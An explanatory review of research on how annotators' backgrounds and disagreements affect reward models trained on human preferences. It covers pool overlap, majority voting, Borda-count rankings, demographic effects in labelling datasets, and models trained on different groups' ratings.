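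Pools can overlap without judging the same texts. If the relevant features of a text are its domain and how cautious it is, pool B does not have to see the ibuprofen question, as long as its members judge some medical answers that differ in caution.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give a medical example in which people write their own prompts and judge the replies. Medical experts are more likely to ask about niche topics, which draw complex answers full of jargon. Their professional focus makes them more likely to prefer such answers. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to favor jargon in answers to niche medical questions. A patient who asks about her rare disease would then get an answer suited to a specialist.

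In that example, the experts' interests determine the prompts. When a developer assigns medical prompts to doctors, the topic of the prompt determines who judges the answers. In both cases, the data leaves out how the other group would have judged those answers.

### What happens when overlap increases

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used the same Anthropic dataset to test the effect of overlap. In the original data, annotators judged ordinary requests for helpfulness and prompts meant to draw out harmful behaviour for harmlessness, so the objective always matched the type of prompt. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels for the missing combinations, which allowed the pair to build six training sets of 30,000 comparisons each, with the share of matched cases ranging from 50% to 100%. In every set, half the labels were for helpfulness and half for harmlessness.

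They compared three reward models, all of which received the objective as an input:

- The *base* model simply adds the objective to its other inputs.
- The *multihead* model first builds one numerical summary of the prompt and answer, without using the objective. It then passes the summary to one of two separate scoring parts, or "heads", one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.
- The *adversarial* model adds a further network that tries to guess the objective from the summary. Training rewards summaries that defeat this guess, which encourages the model to discard clues about the type of prompt and keep the features that affect the choice.

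The table shows how often each model predicted the right choice on new examples. Guessing would give 50%.

| Matched cases in training | Base, mismatched tests | Multihead, mismatched tests | Adversarial, mismatched tests | Adversarial, matched tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 67.6% |
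| 60% | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 67.3% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |

When objective and prompt type coincided fully, all three models scored just below 55% on mismatched cases. The more elaborate designs didn't help, because no design can recover information that the labels don't contain, and the adversarial model scored slightly worse than the others. A developer who tested only matched cases would have seen the adversarial model score 68% and noticed nothing wrong.

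A small overlap, with 3,000 mismatched comparisons among the 30,000, raised the adversarial model's accuracy on mismatched cases by 5.4 points, more than half of the total gain from full mixing. The same change raised the base model's accuracy by only one point. The extra examples let a model learn how helpfulness labels look on harmful prompts, and the adversarial design stops it from relying on the type of prompt instead. More overlap lowered the adversarial model's accuracy on matched cases by about two points.

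This is encouraging but indirect evidence for medicine and law. It suggests that having lawyers judge a tenth of the medical prompts, and doctors a tenth of the legal ones, might help a lot. But the experiment's two groups differed in objective, not background, and the labels for mismatched cases were synthetic. The reward models also received the objective behind each label, whereas such models usually receive no information about the annotator. The researchers measured only how well the reward models predicted choices, not what a language model then wrote.

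Features of the answers can be confounded as well. If cautious answers are nearly always longer, it is hard to learn from pool A's choices whether the pool likes caution or length. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this kind of confounding with a made-up rule that gave following instructions three times the weight of truthfulness, and varied how strongly the two features were correlated in training. On test pairs in which the features pulled in opposite directions, accuracy was 64.5% when they had been uncorrelated in training and 57.8% when they had been strongly correlated. On pairs like those in training, accuracy barely moved, from 69.3% to 67.6%. A reward model trained on one pool's choices can therefore learn a rule that misrepresents what that pool values.

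### Mixed pools and outvoted minorities

A domain can also have annotators from both pools. Suppose 70% of the medical labels come from pool A and 30% from pool B. The cautious answer then wins 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.27 = 0.59 of the comparisons, and the reward model scores it 0.37 points higher. Pool B's labels weaken the preference for caution but don't reverse it. Even with this weak preference, a model with β = 5 and equal starting odds gives the cautious answer 87% of the time.

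Some developers collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. With three annotators drawn at random from the mixed pool, the cautious answer wins 64% of the votes instead of 59%, and with very many annotators it wins nearly all of them. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects take majority votes and treat disagreement as noise. If the disagreement comes from a second pool with different values, the vote removes that pool's influence.

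Averaging annotators' comparisons keeps some of the minority's influence but loses the strength of its views. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer an answer by two points and 40% reject it by five. The answer wins 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.007 = 0.53 of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it slightly above the alternative. But the annotators' own scores average 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8, so by that measure training will favour the answer that is worse for the pool as a whole.

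This happens because an annotator can only choose the other answer, so past a certain point a stronger objection has no effect. The answer wins 53% of comparisons when the minority rejects it by five points. It would win 64% if they rejected it by one point, but still 53% if they rejected it by fifty.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary assistant for college applicants. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the assistant mention the grant less often, which seriously harms students who need the money for the sake of a small convenience to the majority. The researchers use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as income in this example. The pool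 an annotator belongs to is also hidden context.

Giving more weight to strong feelings would not always be an improvement. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. For example, a few annotators who detest any mention of vaccines could keep the subject out of medical answers.

Ordinary comparisons do not contain enough information to rank answers by average score. A win rate of 0.53 could come from the divided pool above, whose average is −0.8, or from a pool in which everyone prefers the answer by about 0.12 points. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover this ranking from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Developers would need additional information, such as several comparisons from each identified annotator.

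### The Borda count

With more than two candidate answers, the result can be stranger. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on hidden context ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a voting rule named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. In their version, the Borda count of an answer a is its average chance of winning against the other candidates:

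BC(a) = (1/n) × Σ p(a, b)

Here n is the number of candidates, p(a, b) is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers a to b, and Σ is the sum over every candidate b. By the theorem, the reward model scores a above b exactly when BC(a) is greater than BC(b).

Halpern and colleagues prove that training puts the answers' scores in the same order as their average actual win rates. Training adjusts each answer's score until the answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate.

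This can go against the majority. For example, suppose 60% of annotators rank a cautious answer first, a direct answer second and a rambling answer third. The other 40% rank the direct answer first, the rambling answer second and the cautious answer third.

| Answer | Beats cautious | Beats direct | Beats rambling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Direct | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
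| Rambling | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

The direct answer gets the highest score, although only 40% of annotators prefer it to the cautious one. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores imply that 58% do. Without the rambling answer, the cautious one would have won. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce many near-copies of one answer, so the number of paraphrases in the sample can also affect the outcome.

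Annotators could exploit this too. If the 60% falsely marked the rambling answer as better than the direct one, the direct answer's average would drop to 0.4 and the cautious answer would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count is well known for giving voters reasons to misreport their preferences.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs picked uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real reward models are trained on few comparisons for each prompt and have to generalise from one prompt to the next. Disagreement is harmless if it amounts to random noise that affects every answer in the same way, because the Borda ranking then matches the ranking by average score. It is more likely to cause problems when a difference in background matters a lot for some answers and hardly at all for others, as income does for the Pell Grant.

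The Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) shows that a compromise can please nobody. In its example, one annotator likes iced coffee and another likes hot coffee. One of them, chosen at random each time, compares coffees of different temperatures, and nobody records who made each choice. In a simulation, a model trained on the combined choices learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator enjoys.

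Dumoulin and colleagues repeated the experiment with text. One simulated annotator liked short sentences and the other liked long ones, and the trained model wrote far more medium-length sentences than either wanted. When a single simulated annotator liked both short and long sentences but not medium ones, the model learned to write both kinds. The model could therefore learn a preference for both lengths, but it failed with two annotators because the training method treated their preferences as one person's.

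One possible answer is to give the model more information about where each choice comes from. *AllotNet* (2026) models moral judgments about who should receive humanitarian aid, and warns that fitting a single reward to many cultures could produce a rule that none of them holds. It uses a gate that sets different weights for different contexts, based on recorded information about each context. This works only if someone has recorded the relevant facts. Dumoulin and colleagues separated their two annotators without names in the simple simulation, but the same approach failed on text.

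### When a pool's values do not become the rule

If pools A and B both favour the cautious answer by one point, that answer wins 73% of comparisons in both domains, regardless of which pool labels which domain. Finding out how often doctors, lawyers and the public actually differ requires measurement.

Even annotator pools with very different values will have little effect on a model if the answers they compare are alike. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the stances that models took on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. Most of the change came when the models learned to imitate example answers. One model, trained on real conversations with an older chatbot, became 38 percentage points more likely to take a neutral position on immigration, with most of that shift coming in the first tenth of training.

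Later training on a standard preference dataset had less effect, making neutral answers on immigration 10 to 17 points less likely, depending on the method. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets usually expressed nearly the same values, so choosing between them taught the model little about values. When they built pairs whose values clearly differed, preference training did change the model's stance. For context-specific priorities, the people or models that write the example answers may therefore matter more than the people who compare answers afterwards.

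A larger pool's labels in one domain can also outweigh a small pool's labels in another. Suppose a reward model fails to distinguish medical from legal prompts, and 10% of its labels come from pool A on medicine and 90% from pool B on law. The cautious answer wins only 32% of all comparisons, so the model will favour directness in medicine, although every medical label came from the cautious pool. Real reward models can usually distinguish medicine from law, but they use the same parameters for both. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that shared parameters can make a simple kind of reward model rank two answers in the wrong order, even when every annotator agrees on the right one. Misranking that pair lets the model fit other comparisons better.

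Finally, the labels have to override what the model learned in pretraining. A reward model usually starts as a language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that it keeps some of that model's values. They trained reward models based on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on identical preference data, so the annotators could not have caused the difference they found between the two families. The Llama-based models gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while the Gemma-based models gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "family".

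More labels reduced the gap, but the two families came close together only after roughly 100,000 comparisons. A third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. In another pair of reward models, whose training method may preserve more of the original model, a large gap remained after more than 630,000 comparisons. Few specialist pools produce nearly that many. But these were general-purpose comparisons, and most probably had little to do with achievement or relationships. Doctors who repeatedly choose between a cautious and a direct answer give a much clearer signal about caution, so fewer of their labels might be enough to change how cautious a model is.

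## How far do judgments of AI answers depend on the annotator's background?

In the invented example, pool A chose the cautious answer 73% of the time and pool B 27%. Researchers have looked for gaps like this mostly between demographic groups, not between professions. They have often used offensive or harmful text instead of AI answers, because people are likely to disagree about such text. Their results seem to conflict, with some studies reporting clear differences between groups and others finding that an annotator's background explains very little.

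### Many ratings from few people

In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) presented POPQUORN, a set of 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people who matched the US population by sex, age and race. For one of its four tasks, 262 people each rated about 50 Reddit comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). The researchers chose mostly borderline comments, where they expected background to matter most.

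A regression estimated the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. Compared with Asian annotators, Black annotators rated the same comment 0.18 points higher and Hispanic annotators rated it 0.41 points lower. People aged 60 to 64 rated it 0.31 points higher than the youngest group. Men's and women's ratings barely differed.

Groups also differed on a task with right answers, in which 459 people highlighted the part of a passage that answered a question. People with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than people with only a high-school education. Pei and Jurgens note that the gaps between racial groups mirror known inequalities in education and economic opportunity. Differences on this task probably reflect schooling more than values.

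The offensiveness analysis accounted for differences in how offensive the comments were, but not for individual annotators' harshness. If one Black annotator finds nearly everything offensive, all 50 of her ratings count as separate evidence about Black annotators, although they reflect one person's temperament.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, repeated the analysis with an *annotator intercept*, which accounts for how harshly each person rates in general. The table shows some of the estimated differences in points, each followed by its standard error. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

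| Comparison | Without annotator intercepts | With annotator intercepts |
|---|---|---|
| Black annotators against Asian annotators | +0.18 (0.04) | +0.19 (0.16) |
| Hispanic annotators against Asian annotators | −0.41 (0.08) | −0.40 (0.28) |
| Ages 30–34 against over 65 | −0.28 (0.04) | −0.28 (0.15) |
| Women against men | −0.02 (0.02) | −0.01 (0.07) |

The estimates hardly changed, but the standard errors grew about three and a half times, and no group difference remained statistically significant. Differences may still exist, since the true gap between Black and Asian annotators could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.13 to +0.50 points.

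Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of independent observations, so on this question the 13,036 ratings carried about as much information as 1,000 ratings from 1,000 different people. A researcher who wants to know about groups needs more people, because asking the same 262 to rate more comments would help little.

Small numbers of ratings weaken another of Pei and Jurgens's findings. White annotators' average ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with the comments' scores in an earlier dataset, compared with about 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators. Pei and Jurgens took this as a sign that the earlier annotators were mostly White. But each comment received only about nine ratings, so a smaller group's average was often just one person's rating, and averages that noisy correlate less well with any other scores.

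### Who asks what, and which answers they like

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". Participants chose their own prompts, though the researchers asked them to spend some conversations on their values or on a controversial subject.

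Different groups raised somewhat different topics. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted which topics people raised. After adjusting for the type of conversation, they found that 11% of the links between a characteristic and a topic were statistically significant, at a threshold that chance alone would meet 1% of the time. Women and non-binary people asked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues than men did, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked more about abortion than people from any other region. Even so, most small clusters of similar prompts were at least as demographically mixed as random samples would be.

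People wrote their own prompts, so differences in which answers groups preferred could come from the topics they chose. Kirk and colleagues therefore also compared people who had asked nearly the same thing. In one cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious people had all asked whether God exists. People in such clusters still preferred different answers, but this doesn't show that their religion or nationality was the reason.

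The models' ranking also changed with the participants' region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, while the small French model Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Some of these differences may be noise, because which of the top ten models came first also varied between random samples of 100 participants.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when a small panel picks one model for everybody. Panels of 100 US men tended to pick models that suited the US population less well than those picked by representative panels. Panels of 100 white Americans picked models that scored slightly better with the whole population than those picked by representative panels, but worse with non-white participants. A developer who checked only the average score would have judged the all-white panels better. The panels chose between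 finished models, so the simulation doesn't show what training a model on their scores would do.

### Groups and individuals

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether demographics help predict what a particular person will say. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a group's average describes each of its members.

Researchers trained a model on 111,780 judgments of whether online comments were toxic, made by 5,002 American annotators. The model had a separate output layer for each annotator. They then added layers shared by annotators of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned annotators to random groups of the same sizes. On an accuracy measure from 0 to 100, the model scored 62.2 for women without group layers, 62.3 with gender layers and 62.4 with random groups. None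 of the four attributes produced a significant gain.

The experiment tested only whether demographics add anything to what the model had already learned from each person's own labels. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group membership can still be useful when nothing else is known about a person.

A difference between groups can also affect training even when it doesn't help predict individual choices. Suppose one group of annotators chooses the cautious answer 65% of the time and another group 55% of the time. The best guess for any member of either group is "cautious", so knowing the group doesn't improve the prediction. But a reward model trained on the first group would score the cautious answer 0.62 points above the alternative, while one trained on the second group would score it only 0.20 points above. With β = 5 and equal starting odds, the resulting language models would give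 the cautious answer 96% and 73% of the time, respectively.

### Differences that depend on the text

Many analyses treat each part of a person's background as a fixed amount to add or subtract. One model in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) has this form:

preference = baseline + age effect + ethnicity effect + politics effect

Each term after the baseline is a *main effect*. In this model, being older shifts liberals' and conservatives' preferences by the same amount. If age affects the two groups differently, there is an *interaction*. An interaction can also involve both a trait of the annotator and a feature of the text, as when women react more strongly than men to one kind of insult but not to others.

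Maurer and colleagues looked for both kinds of effect in four English datasets of offensive, toxic or hateful comments. They included over 300 features of the texts and used a method that shrinks weak or uncertain effects towards zero. In two of the datasets, POPQUORN and Measuring Hate Speech, no annotator characteristic had a main effect that remained after this shrinkage.

Some interactions involving age did remain. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'. In Measuring Hate Speech, older annotators gave lower ratings than younger ones among conservatives, but higher ratings among liberals. An analyst who ignored politics could average these opposite patterns and conclude that age makes no difference.

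Results from the other two datasets were more mixed. Maurer and colleagues randomly split the annotators in D3CODE, who come from many countries, into two halves that had rated the same comments. One main effect appeared in both halves. It came from how much importance a person gives to "care", or protecting vulnerable people from harm, which is a moral value rather than a demographic attribute. Only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both halves, so a pattern found in one pool of annotators may not recur even in a very similar one.

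Orlikowski and colleagues took their toxicity labels from the last dataset. Maurer and colleagues drew three samples from it, and the only main effects that appeared in all three were those of annotators' attitudes to the particular comment, such as whether they thought a website should remove it. Asking that is close to asking whether the comment is toxic, so these effects explain little.

Interactions can also be accidents of small-scale confounding. Hindu annotators in the Measuring Hate Speech dataset seemed to react differently to comments full of slang and misspellings. Maurer and colleagues found that more of these comments had happened to go to Hindu annotators, who tended to rate them as not hateful.

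Demographic main effects sometimes remain after researchers add annotator intercepts. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, analysed about 650 people's judgments of whether English and Spanish tweets were sexist. Gender and age had no significant effect. But Latino annotators had about half the odds of White annotators of calling a tweet sexist, and annotators with only a high-school education had about two-thirds the odds of those with a bachelor's degree. The annotators came from 45 countries, which may have made differences easier to find than in an American sample.

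Mohammadi and colleagues attribute 8% of the variation in labels to demographics, but that figure includes random error and does not measure demographic influence. On the usual assumptions for this kind of model, their estimates imply that differences between tweets account for about 79% of the variation, lasting differences between individuals for 13%, and random error for the remaining 8%.

The most reassuring result comes from *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked 550 people to choose between two courses of action in 2,262 everyday dilemmas, with ten people judging each one. In one dilemma, a cheap trip to Iceland is on sale for five more minutes, and the user hasn't checked her savings or her work schedule. All ten annotators preferred to wait, but the model Grok 4 advised booking.

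Annotators in England, the United States and elsewhere all chose the more empathetic action 42% of the time. Women chose it 41% of the time and men 43%. Age made a little more difference, with 47% for people under 35 and 41% or 42% for the older groups.

However, these are averages over hundreds of dilemmas. Women might choose empathy more often in family disputes and men more often in workplace ones, and the two averages could still match. The result is good evidence that neither group favours empathy more in general, but weak evidence about any particular dilemma. Most of the annotators were also American or British.

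The same study found that models' advice reflects little of people's disagreement. In dilemmas that split the annotators evenly, the 25 models tested repeated the same recommendation more than 91% of the time on average. Even a modest difference between groups could therefore matter if it determined which recommendation a model consistently gave.

### What annotators disagree about

Annotators often disagree in ordinary preference data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several people compared each pair of answers. Not counting mild differences of opinion, annotators disagreed about which answer was better for 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs to find out why. The table gives their main findings, and a pair can have more than one cause.

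| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Level of expertise the answer assumes | 10% | 10% |

Most of these are priorities that differ between medicine, law and fiction. A patient and a doctor may disagree about how much expertise an answer should assume without either being wrong. Zhang and colleagues showed what people disagree about, but they did not connect the disagreements to annotators' backgrounds, so their work doesn't show whether particular groups take particular sides.

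The researchers also found that reward models favored one answer about as strongly when annotators were divided as when they agreed. This happened even when the models were trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's choice.

### Labels without a preference behind them

All these comparisons assume that someone who chooses an answer actually prefers it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is often untrue. Survey researchers have known for decades that people will answer questions even when they have no opinion, and they call such responses *non-attitudes*. People also form *constructed preferences*, opinions they put together on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

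In PRISM, some participants scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once. One participant said "Hello", received a routine greeting, and scored it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues collected 44 repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points and judged 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the figures don't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

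They also used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI model were, from 0 to 100. For three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues gave each annotator an inconsistency score, which compares the spread of the person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with the spread of a random selection of that person's ratings. The more consistent half rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. The researchers report that for 18.6% of prompts, removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful.

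The 18.6% figure may be too high because it seems to combine two sets of changes. In the detailed results, which use simulated panels of five, 17 verdicts changed when only consistent annotators voted and 11 changed when only inconsistent ones did. If the figure includes both, filtering out inconsistent annotators changed about 11% of verdicts.

The inconsistency score can also flag careful annotators as inconsistent. A theme such as self-harm includes both innocent and dangerous requests, and someone who carefully separates them will give widely spread ratings. Some of the annotators the filter removed may therefore have held a coherent but more permissive view. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering produces a better reward model.

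Unstable labels are a poor explanation for the differences between groups. Gender, ethnicity, education, income and politics were weak predictors of who was inconsistent, although that analysis included only 97 people and could have missed small effects. If two groups are equally prone to random answers, the randomness makes them look more alike. For example, if a quarter of all choices were coin flips, a true gap of 20 percentage points would show up as 15.

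A more serious problem is that annotators can each be consistent but interpret the same question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Each would give the same scores if asked again, and the difference between their scores would look like a conflict of values.

### From the public to professionals

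The most useful lesson for medicine, law and creative writing is that measuring differences between groups takes many annotators, not just many ratings. POPQUORN's 262 annotators were too few to establish a gap of a fifth of a point between groups, and JudgmentBench has only 51 lawyers. HealthBench's 60,896 grades came from at most 262 doctors, so they contain much less information about differences between groups of doctors than the same number of independent grades would.

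An annotator's background probably matters more for some prompts than for others. Male and female doctors might agree on almost all answers about headaches but differ over how seriously an answer should take a young woman's chest pain. Comparing their average scores across thousands of conversations could miss this difference, even though it might be the one that matters most to the patient.

The sizes and directions of the effects probably don't carry over. Older Americans react more strongly to hateful words, but that is no reason to think older lawyers give more cautious advice. Professional training could shrink demographic differences by teaching everyone the same standards. It could also create a gap between professionals and the public, which studies of the public alone cannot detect.

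Professionals' labels may not be more stable than laypeople's. Knowledge should reduce non-attitudes (answers given without a settled opinion), since a doctor has some basis for comparing two treatments while many laypeople would be guessing. But Ghafouri and colleagues note that well-informed people also lack settled opinions on questions they have never considered. Professionals may never have considered, for example, how bluntly a chatbot should talk to a frightened stranger.

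Creative writing is probably closest to the tasks in these studies, because it depends on taste and has few right answers. Even there, the studies provide more evidence that individual readers will disagree than that readers of the same gender, age or ethnicity will share a preference.

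## Does a model trained on one group's ratings behave differently?

Annotators' disagreements affect users only if they change how the trained model behaves. Researchers can test this by training otherwise identical models on different groups' ratings and comparing their responses. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, using ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany.

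Each participant rated five answers drawn at random from a pool of 1,761. An "uncensored" model (one without safety filtering) wrote the answers in response to prompts about gender, some of which were hostile. The researchers sometimes told it to reply as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy, so the answers expressed different values. Participants rated each answer on a five-point scale for toxicity, stereotypical bias, helpfulness, sensitivity and emotional awareness (correctly identifying and considering the user's emotions). That makes 25 ratings per person and 27,375 in total.

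### How the groups rated the answers

Ali and colleagues used a regression with a separate intercept for each annotator, which made them less likely to mistake a few harsh raters for a harsh group. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. For emotional awareness, conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants.

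Differences in odds sound larger than the same differences in percentage points. If White participants agreed half the time that an answer was emotionally aware, Black participants would agree about 59% of the time. If liberals agreed half the time, conservatives would agree 56% of the time. If women called an answer toxic half the time, men would do so 45% of the time.

This is stronger evidence of group differences than POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, partly because four times as many people took part. Seven of the 70 regression estimates were significant, all with p-values of about 0.01 or less. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such result. Whether participants lived in Germany or the United States made no significant difference to any of the five ratings.

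### How the models differed

The researchers then used DPO to train pairs of models, one on each group's ratings, with equal numbers of ratings from both groups. They did this with seven uncensored base models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded the results. It could give any toxicity score from 0 to 1, but scored emotional awareness as either 0 or 1. The table compares the differences in ratings with the average differences between the trained models.

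| Trait | Groups compared | Who gave higher ratings | Whose model scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Women and men | Women | Men's, by 0.035 |
| Emotional awareness | Liberals and conservatives | Conservatives | Liberals', by 0.049 |
| Emotional awareness | White and Black participants | Black participants | White participants', by 0.046 |

These differences are small. A gap of 0.049 means GPT-4o-mini judged about five more answers in every 100 to be emotionally aware. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gap between the women's and men's models. But training on everyone's emotional awareness ratings raised that score by only 0.083, so the 0.049 gap between groups was more than half as large as the effect of training.

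The differences also seemed limited to the trait the annotators had rated. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness from models trained on men's.

Both models in each pair started from the same base model, so pretraining cannot explain the gap between them. Repeating the comparison with seven base models also helps rule out chance differences between training runs, which do occur. On a general-knowledge test, for example, the models trained on White and Black participants' ratings differed by as much as 2.9 percentage points, but which one scored higher varied between pairs, and the average difference was close to zero.

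A bigger worry is that the result may depend on who happened to take part, because all seven base models learned from the same people's ratings. Only 138 participants were Black, so that group's training set had at most 690 ratings, and the White group's had the same number. Each set covered well under half of the 1,761 answers, so the two models learned largely from different answers. A different 138 people might have produced a different gap, and the reported p-values don't account for this. A useful control would be to train models on random groups of the same size, much as Orlikowski and colleagues did in their prediction experiment, but Ali and colleagues did not include one.

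Each model also learned from people who often disagreed with one another. Within groups, agreement on toxicity, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants.

### Why did generous raters produce lower-scoring models?

Conservative and Black participants rated the answers higher for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower for it. Ali and colleagues attribute the differences between models to differences in how the groups judge harm and emotional quality, but this does not explain the reversal. The explanations that follow are inferences that nobody has tested on these data.

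DPO learns only from which of two answers received the higher rating. If Black participants had rated every answer one point higher, the same answers would still have been preferred and the trained model would have been the same. A group that rates generously therefore has no particular reason to produce a higher-scoring model. The gap must come from which answers each group preferred, or from how clearly it separated good answers from bad ones.

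Generous raters may distinguish less clearly between answers. If someone gives nearly every answer a high mark, few pairs have a clear winner, and a mediocre answer can easily end up as the preferred one. Stricter raters would then teach the trait more effectively. This would also fit the toxicity result, since women rated the answers as more toxic and the model trained on their ratings was less toxic. However, Black participants agreed with one another about toxicity more than White participants did, so their ratings were not obviously less informative. The researchers give no agreement figures by group for emotional awareness.

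The grader, GPT-4o-mini, could also be responsible for the gaps in emotional awareness. It may judge emotional awareness more like White and liberal participants do. Models trained on those participants' ratings would then score higher even if Black and conservative users found the other models more considerate. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with the grader about 85% of the time. The disagreement rate of about 15% is three times the size of the gaps. Errors that consistently favoured one group's idea of empathy would not cancel out over many answers, as random errors largely would.

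The experiment is reasonable evidence that the models behave differently. But unless people from each group rate the trained models' answers, it is poor evidence that one model is better for the people who use it.

### Keeping or discarding disagreement

Participants disagreed in their ratings of about 85% of the answers, and Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling these disagreements. They do not publish the size of each training set, but the number of labels can be estimated from the study's design.

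| Treatment of the ratings | Approximate number of labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority votes suppress minority views. This is hard to judge because the training sets differed in size. Training on unanimous answers may have done badly only because it used about a twentieth of the labels.

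The middle three rows allow a fairer comparison, because each method gives one label per answer. Averaging did much better than majority voting and almost as well as keeping every rating. But an average doesn't preserve disagreement, since ratings of 1 and 5 have the same average as two ratings of 3. The benefit may come from using every person's rating, which reduces random error, rather than from preserving minority views.

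The majority vote must also often have lacked a majority, because each answer had about three raters choosing among five options. The researchers broke ties at random, so when an answer had two raters who disagreed, the "majority" rating was one of theirs picked by chance. This probably explains why majority voting did little better than using one person's rating. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a large group consistently outvotes a small one.

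Two other technical choices each changed toxicity by more than the gap between the women's and men's models. With a yes-or-no rating instead of the five-point scale, toxicity fell by 0.198 rather than 0.242, although this version also dropped all neutral ratings. When the researchers trained on both traits at once, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, lowered it by only 0.020.

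### How reward models treat dialects and minority groups

Researchers have also tested finished reward models, whose annotators' backgrounds are mostly unknown. These tests can reveal unequal treatment, but not whether it comes from the annotators.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) took 1,843 prompts from a standard test of reward models, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and used software to translate them from mainstream American English into African American English. All 17 reward models picked the preferred answer less often after translation. Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average and seven at most, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 models.

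In one example of the choice between caution and directness, a user asks for help interpreting blood test results. When both answers were in mainstream English, one reward model gave the higher score to the answer that warned of its limits and recommended a health professional. The same model favoured the answer that eagerly offered to review the results when both were in African American English, even though the question was the same. Mire and colleagues chose this case to illustrate the errors, so it does not show how common they are.

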